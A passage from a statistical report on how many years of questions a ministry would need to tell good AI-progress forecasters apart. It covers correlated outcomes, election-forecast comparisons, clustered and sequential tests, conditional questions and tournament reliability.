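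Suppose A still differs from B by 0.2 on every question, but now says 70% on 20 questions and 30% on the other 20. A might think models will improve quickly at coding but slowly at using computers. Both advisers expect 20 questions to resolve Yes, so they agree on the overall pace and differ only on individual questions. In a fast year, A has an expected lead of 0.08 on each of the first 20 questions and an expected deficit of 0.16 on each of the rest. In a slow year, the two groups swap. Either way, A loses by an average of 0.04 per question, the true difference in skill.

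| Questions on which A is above B | Questions on which A is below B | Design effect | Years needed at 40 questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 15.04 | 73.7 |
| 35 | 5 | 8.74 | 42.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 4.24 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 15 | 1.54 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.64 | 3.1 |

In every row, the outcomes have a correlation of 0.36 and A's forecasts are equally bad. Only the direction of the disagreement changes, but the time needed falls from 74 years to just over three. In the last row, the design effect is below 1 because the effects of the pace cancel out and leave less noise than independent questions would.

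Comparing forecasters on the same questions, as the ministry does, therefore removes the luck of a fast year only if both advisers were equally exposed to it. If two advisers differ only on pace, each year gives only one draw for comparing them. Real advisers are probably somewhere between these extremes. By Todd's count, many forecasters expected too little progress. They would all have lost to almost anyone more optimistic, and most of the score differences would have favored the more optimistic forecaster.

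This is a problem for the ministry, because it may want advice about the pace of progress most of all. Whether to build power stations or rewrite a school curriculum may depend more on how fast AI improves overall than on which benchmark improves first. A year of questions gives fairly good evidence of which adviser understands the details, but little evidence of which one has the better view of the pace.

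### The same problem in election forecasting

US presidential elections are a close parallel. Forecasters give probabilities for 50 states and the District of Columbia, but polls that underestimate one candidate tend to do so in many states at once. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) credits the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with allowing for this better than its competitors did in the 2016 election. Its model included a possible polling bias common to every state, with a standard error that appeared to be about 2%. Forecasters can use past elections to estimate how much this bias varies, though they can't estimate the bias itself from one election.

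Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, ask how many elections it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. They consider a forecaster who predicts N state results in each of T elections, where results from the same election have correlation ρ and different elections are independent. If σ² is the variance of a single result (1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one), the forecaster's measured accuracy has variance:

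σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

This is the design-effect formula applied to T periods. Adding states reduces only the first term. In the two-adviser example, the second term makes up 96% of the variance of a year's average score difference. Grimmer and colleagues add that moving from states to counties would almost certainly raise ρ, because neighbouring counties share polling errors and campaign efforts.

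### How many elections it takes

Grimmer and colleagues first consider only forecasts of the national winner and treat elections as independent. They compare a forecaster with a pundit who flips a coin, and count the elections needed before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. One who is right 85% of the time needs 12, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559. After a single election, the 75% forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit and a 50% chance of being tied.

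They then score probabilities instead of calls. Suppose the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden on the eve of the 2020 election. A forecaster who says 89% every time needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who says 50%. The same forecaster needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have the same chance against someone who says 85%.

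The earlier sample-size formula gives almost the same answer. A 95% chance of being ahead requires an expected lead of 1.645 standard errors, so 1.645², or about 2.71, replaces 7.84. With p = 0.89 and an error of 0.04, the result is 2.71 × 4 × 0.89 × 0.11/0.04², or about 660 elections. For the forecaster who says 50%, the result is seven elections. Distinguishing 89% from 85% with the stricter two-sided test and 80% power would take about 1,920 elections.

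Grimmer and colleagues simulated state results by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drawing complete electoral maps from it, so the states' results were correlated as they were in the model. They generated 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections each. A perfect forecaster, who knew the true state probabilities, competed against four others, whose forecasts stayed the same in every election. The table shows how many elections it took to reliably distinguish the perfect forecaster's advantage from zero at the 95% level.

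| Competing forecast | State Brier scores | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 17 | 529 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 302 | More than 1,000 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 29 | 39 |

State forecasts shorten the wait considerably compared with national totals, but it still takes 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to collect between 714 and 1,122 state results. These figures are optimistic because the simulation repeats the same race under the same conditions. The relationship between polls and votes changes over time, so a method that works well in one decade may do worse in the next.

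The national totals take longer because only some states decide the election. A forecaster can score better on average across the states and still do worse on the overall result by being slightly wrong in a few large, close states. The ministry would have the same problem with an adviser who does well on 35 minor benchmarks and badly on the five that affect its decisions.

Grimmer and colleagues also compare actual forecasts of the national vote share. Models based mainly on polls were more accurate in 2008 and 2012 than the average model based on economic conditions and incumbency, but less accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.9 percentage points for the poll-based models and 1.0 for the others. Anyone who had chosen a method after the first two elections would have based the choice on two data points.

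### Objections to the election result

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the comparison with a coin-flipper overstates the problem. Forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and counting only winners discards most of the information. Predicting that Ronald Reagan would win about 60% of the two-party vote in 1984 is a much greater achievement than calling a coin toss correctly. Models using economic conditions and incumbency also correctly predicted the winners from 1984 to 1996, when elections were not close. A coin-flipper looks competitive mainly because most elections since 2000 have been nearly tied.

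Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight, whose comments Gelman includes, objects to using a coin-flipper as the baseline because someone guessing at random would not know that Wyoming reliably votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic, and would score badly on such states. Morris proposes comparing forecasters with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, and scoring both on vote shares. He expects forecasters to outperform random guessing much sooner on that measure, perhaps almost immediately.

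Grimmer and colleagues reply that it would take until 2028 to distinguish a forecaster who started in 1980 and is right 85% of the time from the coin-flipper. Distinguishing the forecaster from a better-informed pundit would take even longer. Gelman agrees about the pundit, who could match any published forecast by repeating it, but maintains that vote margins already show that the models are much better than chance.

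The economist Rajiv Sethi suggests using prediction markets as the test, and suspects that a coin-flipper betting on them would lose very large sums. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds*, imagine a trader who believes a model's forecasts and bets on them. No model beat the market on the main presidential contract, but some beat it convincingly on less prominent races. Those races give some evidence about the models beyond the presidential result, although races decided on the same day can share a polling error.

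The dispute is mostly about rejecting bad forecasts. Gelman, who works on The Economist's model, agrees that accuracy alone can't identify the best of several reasonable forecasts, because there are too few elections and both the models and the conditions keep changing. Vote margins measure each state's result more precisely than wins and losses do, but a national polling error shifts all the margins together, so the number of elections still limits the comparison.

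A single election can still be useful for checking a forecast. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) checks FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts, and allows for correlation between states when it tests the closest ones. It estimates that correlation from how often two states chose the same candidate between 1976 and 2016. FiveThirtyEight predicted the winner of each state very well, but it underestimated Donald Trump's vote shares by a modest, statistically significant amount. One election cannot show whether that error came from a lasting fault in the method or from a polling bias that happened to favour Biden that year.

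### How far the comparison with AI applies

A year of questions about AI benchmarks resembles an election because many results arrive together and a shared error can affect nearly all of them. Splitting a mathematics benchmark into algebra, geometry and number theory would be like adding counties to an election forecast, since it would produce more questions but few new facts about the pace of progress. As with elections, it is also easier to reject bad forecasts than to rank good ones. If an adviser expected AI companies' revenue to stay flat in 2025, when it grew far beyond the survey's median forecast, we can detect the mistake without a long record. Two advisers who both expected rapid growth, at slightly different rates, are much harder to separate.

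AI questions have some advantages over elections. They cover laws, company revenue and product releases as well as benchmarks, and the pace of scaling probably affects a new law much less than a coding score. A varied list should therefore have a lower average correlation than a list of benchmarks alone, though estimating how much lower requires data on AI outcomes. AI questions can also resolve more often than every four years. If the pace in the example changed independently every quarter, with ten questions per quarter, the ministry would need about 21 years instead of 74. But a burst of investment or a new training method can affect progress for several quarters, so successive quarters are unlikely to be fully independent.

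AI forecasters have less data than election forecasters, who can use decades of polls and results to estimate how large the shared error usually is. Benchmarks for current AI systems cover only a few years, and developers' methods changed substantially during that time. The ministry therefore has to guess ρ as well as its advisers' skill. In the example, if ρ were 0.10 instead of 0.36, the time needed would fall from 74 years to 24.

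## Statistical tests and question designs for correlated records

The ministry can allow for the correlation that a shared driver creates when it analyses a finished record, or it can ask questions that depend less on the driver. Better analysis can prevent false conclusions, but it can't make up for a record that covers too few years. Better questions can sometimes reduce the number of years needed, though usually by measuring something narrower.

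### Clustered standard errors

The paired t-test assumes that the average score difference is roughly normally distributed and that the differences on individual questions are independent. With Brier scores, the average is usually close to normal because no single difference can exceed 1. The independence assumption is less reliable, and in the example of the fast and slow years, the test made the worse adviser look significantly better 42% of the time.

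Clustered standard errors do not assume that questions within a cluster are independent. Miller recommends them for AI tests whose questions come in sets, such as several questions about one passage of text. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each question's score difference and adds up the remainders within each cluster. To get the standard error, the analyst squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of questions. If questions in a cluster tend to favour the same forecaster, their remainders reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the remainders mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

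The correction can be large. One of Miller's examples is a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. Its clustered standard error is 1.88 times the ordinary one. By the design-effect formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On a reading test the ratio is just over three. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now automates such comparisons, but the analyst still has to decide which questions to group together.

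That decision is difficult for AI progress because the clusters must be independent of each other. If the ministry clusters its questions by benchmark, a year of fast progress still affects many clusters at once, so the standard error remains too small. If it clusters by year, the clusters may be nearly independent, but it will have only a few.

With one year of data, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. With two equally large years, it captures on average half of the true variance, and with three, two-thirds. The usual threshold of 1.96 is also too low, because the analyst estimates the spread from so few values. The table shows how often the formula would produce a significant difference between two equally skilled forecasters, assuming that yearly averages are normally distributed.

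| Years of data | False alarms at the usual 1.96 threshold | Correct threshold for yearly averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 12.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 |

The simplest fix is to average the score differences within each year and run an ordinary t-test on the yearly averages, using the thresholds in the last column. This keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, but with three years of data, the average lead must be more than four standard errors from zero to be significant.

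### The block bootstrap and models with period effects

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by creating many artificial records from the real one. The ordinary version builds each artificial record by randomly drawing as many questions as the real record contains, with replacement, and then recalculates the average difference. If one forecaster leads in at least 97.5% of the artificial records, the analyst calls the lead significant. Drawing questions individually discards the correlation between them, so the ordinary bootstrap fails in the same way as the t-test.

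A block bootstrap resamples whole periods rather than individual questions, which preserves the correlation within each period. It needs no formula for the standard error and works with unusual scores. But the blocks have to be long enough to be nearly independent of each other, and quarterly blocks are probably too short for AI progress.

The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are few blocks. Suppose the same forecaster leads in all three years of a record. Every artificial record then contains only years in which that forecaster led, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about who is better. Yet if two forecasters were equally skilled, one of them would lead in all three years 25% of the time. With five years, the chance is still about 6%.

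Another approach is to model the score differences directly:

Score difference = lasting difference in skill + effect of the period + noise on the question

The period effect is anything that shifts all the differences in a given year, such as fast progress that favours the more optimistic adviser. With one year of data, the analyst can estimate only the sum of the skill difference and that year's effect. To separate the two, the analyst has to treat the yearly effects as random draws and estimate how much they vary, because a freely estimated effect for every year would absorb the skill difference. With three years, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the yearly averages runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. A prior can narrow that range, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior.

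Such models can also include an effect for each question's difficulty. This is useful when forecasters have answered different questions, but unnecessary when they have answered the same ones.

### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes a simpler method, which gives correlated questions less weight. The platform devised it in 2024 to compare AI bots with professional forecasters. Each of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, receives a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). A repeated question gets a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. Staff use their judgement to weight questions that are merely similar. About 40% of the questions in the first contest had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

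Metaculus then runs a weighted t-test. It divides the weighted standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the total weight, so the total weight serves as the effective sample size. Setting it equal to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] shows what correlation the weights imply:

ρ = [(N + 1)/log₂(N + 1) − 1]/(N − 1)

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
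| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 8.6 | 0.11 |

Under these weights, two related questions count for barely more than one, but the implied correlation in a large group is quite low. This makes some sense if the questions are thresholds on a single quantity, because distant thresholds are less correlated than neighbouring ones. The weights suit a shared driver less well, because their total keeps growing with the logarithm of N, while for a fixed correlation ρ the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.36, as in the fast-year example, 400 questions are worth 2.8 independent ones but would count as 8.6 under these weights.

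Even so, the weights can prevent serious mistakes. In the example, the worse adviser looked better, with a t statistic of 3.2, after a fast year in which 32 of 40 questions resolved Yes. If the ministry treats all 40 questions as one group, the statistic falls to about 1.1 and the cutoff for significance rises to about 2.7, so the false result disappears. But suppose the questions cover eight benchmarks, with five thresholds each, and the ministry treats each benchmark as its own group. The total weight is then 17 instead of 5, and the worse adviser still looks significantly better in about 22% of all years. The method works only if someone recognises that the questions share a driver and groups them together. Metaculus acknowledges that choosing the weights is partly subjective and that the method doesn't capture all the covariance between questions.

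Weighting questions can also change a ranking. One bot had scored badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. It rose from 13th to 6th once those three counted as 1.5 questions and other groups of questions also counted for less. Another bot, with over 100 forecasts, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus takes such large moves as a sign of how much noise remains in a record of that length.

As a check, Metaculus ran a weighted bootstrap that resampled individual questions. Metaculus expected the bootstrap intervals to be wider than the t-test intervals, but they were usually narrower. For one bot with a total weight of only five, the bootstrap interval ran from −4 to 10 and the t-test interval from −115 to 130. Metaculus therefore chose the t-test as its standard method.

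The framework also guards against selection inflating the winner's score. The bots answered more than 300 questions, of which the professionals answered about 100. Metaculus planned to pick the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals had not answered, choose from those ten the team with the most accurate median forecast, and compare that team with the professionals once, on the shared questions. This removes luck specific to the selection questions, but not luck that affects a whole quarter, because both sets of questions resolved in the same three months. Similarly, if the ministry chose an optimistic adviser using half the questions from a year of fast AI progress, that adviser would probably do well on the other half too.

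### Questions that resolve early

A record can also be misleading because of which questions have resolved so far. A question such as "Will X happen before 2034?" can resolve Yes at any time, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. Early results therefore favour forecasters who expect events to happen.

Metaculus illustrates this with a ten-year tournament of 100 such questions. Each has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, with that chance spread evenly over the decade. A perfect forecaster says 20% every time, and an optimist says 50%. After one year, about two questions have resolved, both Yes. The optimist has a Brier score of 0.25 on those, and the perfect forecaster has 0.64. The optimist stays ahead for nine years. The perfect forecaster takes the lead in the tenth year, when about 80 questions resolve No, with a score of 0.16 against 0.25.

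Questions on AI milestones often have this form, so an adviser who expects rapid progress can look good partway through a record for this reason alone. Metaculus's remedy is to leave out every question until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is already known. In the ten-year example, this means waiting ten years for any result. The ministry could instead ask each year whether the event will happen that year, which would give it both Yes and No answers every December.

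### Forecasting one question at a time

Another advantage of yearly or monthly questions is that forecasters can learn from one result before they make the next forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid built a theory of evaluation around this idea, which he called the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), combining "probabilistic" or "predictive" with "sequential". In the procedure Dawid describes in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the forecaster sees the results so far, forecasts the next one, sees it, and repeats. *Prequential probability*, by Dawid and Vovk, adds the principle that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed, so nobody has to know what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.

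The mathematics is simple. Let p be the probability of Yes given everything that has happened before the question resolves, including all earlier outcomes. The score difference between forecasts q′ and q has an expected value that depends on p, plus a noise term:

Noise = −2(q′ − q)(X − p)

Given the past, the outcome X has an average of p, so the noise has an average of zero, whatever the noise on earlier questions was. The noise terms on any two questions are therefore uncorrelated. The outcomes may be closely linked, but that link is already part of p. Mathematicians call such noise terms a martingale difference sequence.

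*Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) uses this property to construct confidence intervals for the difference between two forecasters. The variance depends on p(1 − p), which nobody observes, so the paper replaces it with its largest possible value, 1/4. With Brier scores, the standard error is then at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical gap between the two forecasts. MacKay derived the same bound by assuming that the questions were independent, but this derivation doesn't need that assumption.

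In an example from Dawid that resembles the shared driver, every pair of outcomes in a long series has the same correlation. The average of the outcomes does not converge to its true mean as the series grows, because all of them contain a common part. But a forecaster who predicts each outcome from the earlier ones soon becomes accurate, because those outcomes reveal the common part.

The same thing happens in the fast-year example if the questions resolve one after another. Adviser A initially gives a fast year a five-in-six chance and B gives it a one-in-two chance, so they forecast 70% and 50% on the first question. If it resolves Yes and both update correctly, they forecast 77% and 68% on the second. After another Yes, they forecast 79% and 76% on the third. Their disagreement about the pace affects about three questions instead of 40.

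If B instead keeps saying 50% all year, A will win by a wide margin and deserve to, because B ignored the evidence. But the test measures only who forecast better on the questions so far. A's 70% scores well in a fast year but would lose in a slow one, so the result doesn't show which adviser will do better next year.

The difficulty therefore comes from questions that are open at the same time. If the ministry collects all 40 forecasts in January and the questions resolve in December, no forecaster can learn the pace from earlier results, so the pace becomes part of the noise on every question.

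### Tests that allow stopping at any time

As results arrive each week, the ministry will be tempted to check the scores and stop once a lead looks convincing. With an ordinary test, this raises the false alarm rate. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 questions and let an analyst stop early at 150, 300 or 450 if the t-test was significant at the 5% level. The false alarm rate rose to 12%, and in some of their examples it reached 15%. They suspect that such stopping is common, for example when an analyst tries a method on a small part of the data and continues only if the results look promising.

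Their alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the crowd is at least as good as the adviser. Suppose the crowd says 50% and the adviser says 70%. The crowd has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below 60%, the midpoint. The ministry starts with an imaginary stake of 1. A Yes multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a No multiplies it by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the true probability is exactly 60%, the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true probability is lower, the stake shrinks on average.

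If the crowd is at least as good on every question, the ministry has no advantage in its bets, and the chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it keeps betting. The ministry can therefore check its stake after every question and reject the claim that the crowd is at least as good as soon as the stake reaches 20. Statisticians call the size of the stake an e-value. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses the same idea to test whether events happen as often as a forecaster predicts.

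This freedom lowers the test's power. If the adviser's 70% is exactly right on every question, the stake has an 80% chance of reaching 20 within roughly 200 questions. A one-sided t-test with a fixed sample size would need about 130 for the same power.

Rejecting the claim that the crowd is at least as good every time shows only that the adviser was sometimes better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days. With enough data, a powerful test would reject the claim that this forecaster is never better. Choe and Ramdas therefore test the average difference up to each point in time and construct confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that hold at all times at once. In 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019, their 95% sequence showed the Las Vegas bookmakers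 ahead of FiveThirtyEight on average from about the 10,000th game.

Neither method assumes that outcomes are independent or that conditions stay the same, which suits a fast-changing field. But both become much weaker when questions overlap. If forecasts take three rounds to resolve, Choe and Ramdas split the record into three strands, with questions 1, 4, 7 and so on in the first, so that each question resolves before the next forecast in its strand. A ministry that asks one question a week, each open for a year, would have 52 strands with one question a year in each. The method averages the stakes across strands instead of multiplying them. Even if every question resolved Yes at the odds above, the average would take 20 years to reach 20.

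### Short questions in sequence

To benefit from the sequential approach, the ministry should ask questions that open and close quickly and overlap little. It could ask each month about the next month's model releases, benchmark scores or company revenue. This would give it 12 rounds a year, and the evidence would soon outweigh the advisers' different starting assumptions about the pace.

This design doesn't test long-range forecasting. It rewards advisers who follow the news and update quickly, who may not be the best at forecasting the next five years. Metaculus raises the same concern, saying that its framework doesn't settle whether the best forecasters on one-year questions deserve trust on 100-year questions. Short-range questions can also be too easy. Many benchmarks barely change in a month, so sensible forecasters will give nearly the same probabilities, and it takes many questions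 to test such small differences.

### Forecasts conditional on the driver

The ministry can keep the one-year horizon if it asks about the pace separately. Each adviser gives one probability that the year will be fast. For each of the 40 questions, they also give two conditional forecasts, one for a fast year and one for a slow year. In December, the ministry scores the pace forecast and the 40 conditional forecasts for the kind of year that occurred, and discards the other 40. Because it scores a conditional forecast only when the condition holds, advisers still do best by giving their honest probabilities.

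In the original example, A and B would give the same conditional forecasts, 80% for a fast year and 20% for a slow one. Their 40 apparent disagreements were a single disagreement about whether the chance of a fast year was five in six or one in two. The true chance was one in two, so A was off by one-third. By the formula for independent questions, detecting that error takes 7.84/(1/3)², or about 71 years. The minimum is unchanged because the new design can't produce more years, but the ministry can now see that it has one result about the pace instead of 40.

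Suppose the advisers agree that a fast year has a 50% chance. B gives the correct conditional forecasts of 80% and 20%, while a third adviser, C, forecasts 60% and 40%. On ordinary questions, both would say 50% every time, so the ministry could never tell them apart. On conditional questions, C is off by 20 percentage points each time, and the outcomes are independent once the pace is known. The ministry then needs about 125 questions to tell B from C, which takes just over three years at 40 a year.

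| What the advisers disagree about | Ordinary questions | Pace forecast plus conditional forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a fast year (A and B) | About 74 years | About 71 years |
| What would follow from a fast or slow year (B and C) | Never distinguishable | About 3 years |

These figures hold only if the measure of the driver captures everything the questions have in common. The ministry might define a fast year by the growth in computing power used to train the largest models, but a new training method could speed up progress without affecting that growth. If a correlation of 0.05 remained after conditioning, the design effect with 40 questions a year would be 2.95, and separating B from C would take about nine years instead of three.

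Conditional forecasts also take more effort. With two scenarios, half the forecasts go unused, and with four scenarios, three-quarters do. Conditional forecasts describe what tends to accompany a fast year, which may differ from what would happen if a government caused one. Still, of these designs, conditional forecasting is the closest to an adviser's real work.

Conditional forecasts can also help the ministry choose its questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then estimated the probability of each event and how much each outcome would change their view of the risk. Among questions resolving by 2030,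 a selection of those from the interviews was on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

That comparison rests on the expectations of eight people, and none of the questions had yet resolved. It also measures how much a question would reveal about extinction risk, not about a forecaster's skill. A question about an unlikely warning sign may be very informative about the risk but almost useless for ranking forecasters, because nearly everyone will correctly expect the sign not to appear. McCaslin and colleagues also describe their process as particularly labour-intensive.

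### Differences between laboratories and departures from trend

Another way to reduce the effect of the overall pace of progress is to ask about comparisons. A fast year may raise both Anthropic's and Google's scores, but it has less effect on which of them is ahead in December. The ministry could also ask whether progress on a given benchmark will exceed the median across all 40. Because the comparison is with the median, about half of those questions resolve Yes in any year, fast or slow, so an adviser can't win just by being optimistic about everything.

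The trend has to be the one that occurs during the year. If the ministry draws a trend line in January and asks which benchmarks will finish above it, a fast year will put most of them above the line, and the outcomes will again depend on a shared driver.

Comparison questions can also share causes. If all 40 questions ask whether Anthropic will beat Google on different benchmarks, one strong release could decide most of them. A year of fast progress driven by computing power may also help the laboratory with the most chips. The ministry should therefore vary the laboratories and subjects across questions. Even then, the design provides no evidence about who best understands the overall pace of progress, because it is meant to remove the effect of that pace.

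### Full distributions instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no question about a benchmark score discards most of the result. If the threshold is 50%, scores of 51% and 90% both count as Yes. A question that asks for a full probability distribution over possible scores uses the exact score.

If a quantity is normally distributed and errors in the forecast median are small, about 1.57 times as many questions are needed when each asks about a threshold with a 50% chance of being passed as when each asks for a full distribution scored with the log score. For a threshold with a 10% chance, almost three times as many are needed. One distribution can also replace a group of threshold questions, so nobody has to decide how to weight the thresholds.

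Distributions are harder to give, and a forecaster whose range is too narrow can lose heavily on one surprising result. In its first bot contest, Metaculus converted numeric questions into several yes-or-no questions, partly because its software interface for distributions was too complex. Full distributions provide more information about each question without adding any years of data. The questions within a year also still share a driver, since a fast year can raise all the numbers together.

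### Generating questions automatically

Until recently, people had to write nearly all of these questions, which limited every design. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents do most of this work. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, agents searched the web, drafted 14,073 questions and wrote precise resolution criteria. Other agents then rejected questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

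Bosse and colleagues estimate from a human check of 100 questions that about 96% were valid, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so resolving the full set by hand would have taken over 300 hours.

With so many questions, even small differences between AI models looked clear. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 to GPT-5's 0.149, and it came first in all 10,000 bootstrap samples. If each sample drew single questions, as an ordinary bootstrap does, this result shows that the lead was stable across that quarter's questions, but not how the models would compare in a different quarter.

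Bosse and colleagues list independent outcomes among the qualities they want in questions, and they checked for variety by having a language model compare random pairs within each topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. But outcomes on different subjects can still have a common cause. Many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and these almost always resolved No. Overall, 29% of the questions resolved Yes, while the forecasting models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. A model could therefore improve its scores on many unrelated subjects at once by assigning lower probabilities.

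The amount of information in 1,499 questions depends on such links. If questions on the same topic have a correlation of 0.05 and the 12 topics are unrelated, they provide about as much information as 150 independent questions. If the same correlation applies across all topics, they provide about as much as 20. Adding questions on the same topics and dates would hardly change either number.

None of the 12 topics was AI, and Bosse and colleagues name both AI development and conditional questions as directions for future work. For records on AI progress, easily produced questions would be most useful in small batches over time. Suppose the ministry has 520 questions and any two that are open together have a correlation of 0.36. Asking all of them in January is equivalent to asking about 2.8 independent questions. Asking ten a week, with each batch resolving before the next one opens, raises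 that to about 123, but tests only how well an adviser can forecast one week ahead.

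## Forecasting tournaments on general questions

Tournaments on politics, economics and other general subjects have produced much larger records than exist for AI progress, so they are useful for seeing how quickly skill becomes visible in practice. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of a season, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters.

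### How stable accuracy is

Reliability is the share of the variation in forecasters' scores that comes from lasting differences between them rather than chance. To estimate it, researchers randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves, score each half, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation would be about zero if the scores were pure luck and 1 if each half measured skill perfectly.

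*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), reports that the correlation was 0.75 in the Good Judgment Project. The sample was 515 forecasters from four seasons who answered an average of 43 questions each, so each half contained only about 21. The scores compared each forecaster with others on the same question, which adjusts for difficulty.

Doubling the number of questions raises a reliability of r to 2r/(1 + r), so a reliability of 0.75 for half a record becomes about 0.86 for the full record. In general, n questions give a reliability of n/(n + k), where k is the noise variance on one question divided by the variance of skill among forecasters. For these volunteers, k is only about 7.

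That looks far better than the earlier calculations. Reliability plays the same role as the weight on the record in the shrinkage formula, and that weight was only 0.29 for 40 questions in the earlier example. Much of the difference probably comes from who is competing. Volunteers range from careless guessers to brilliant forecasters, while a ministry's shortlist should contain only fairly good ones. The table shows how reliability falls as the forecasters become closer in skill, if the noise on each question stays the same.

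| Spread of true skill | 20 questions | 40 questions | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As wide as among the volunteers | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Half as wide | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

In reality the fall would be less steep, because forecasters of similar skill also tend to give similar forecasts, which reduces the noise.

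Comparing random halves of a forecaster's record also makes skill look more stable than it is, because both halves come from the same seasons. If events in one season happened to suit the forecaster's outlook, both halves benefit. The correlation between leaderboard ranks was only 0.37 from the second season to the third and 0.44 from the third to the fourth. Shared luck may not explain the whole drop, since these figures come from a different analysis and forecasters can change their effort or methods between seasons. But anyone hiring a forecaster based on last year's record needs to know how well one year predicts the next, and the season-to-season correlations are closer to measuring that. In the project's prediction markets, which ranked traders by earnings, these correlations were lower still, at 0.25 and 0.18.

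These correlations also determine how far we should expect a top forecaster's score to fall back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. With a correlation of 0.75, forecasters who score two standard deviations above average on one half will average 1.5 above on the other. With a correlation of 0.4, which is closer to the figures between seasons, they will average 0.8 above. Their scores can fall even if their skill hasn't, because the luck in an extreme score doesn't carry over.

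For an organiser with enough resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. This advice is for building a strong crowd from a very mixed field. The organiser will combine the selected forecasters' predictions, so a few members who were merely lucky do little harm. The advice is therefore compatible with the earlier calculation that 100 questions have only a 17% chance of detecting a typical error of 0.1. A ministry that wants to prove that one good adviser is better than another has a much harder task.

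### Latent skill and shorter tests

Some questions measure skill better than others. An easy arithmetic problem can separate weak pupils from average ones but not average pupils from excellent ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for standardised tests, estimates each person's skill together with each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Such a model can also adjust for when a forecast was made, since the answer is often nearly obvious by the final week.

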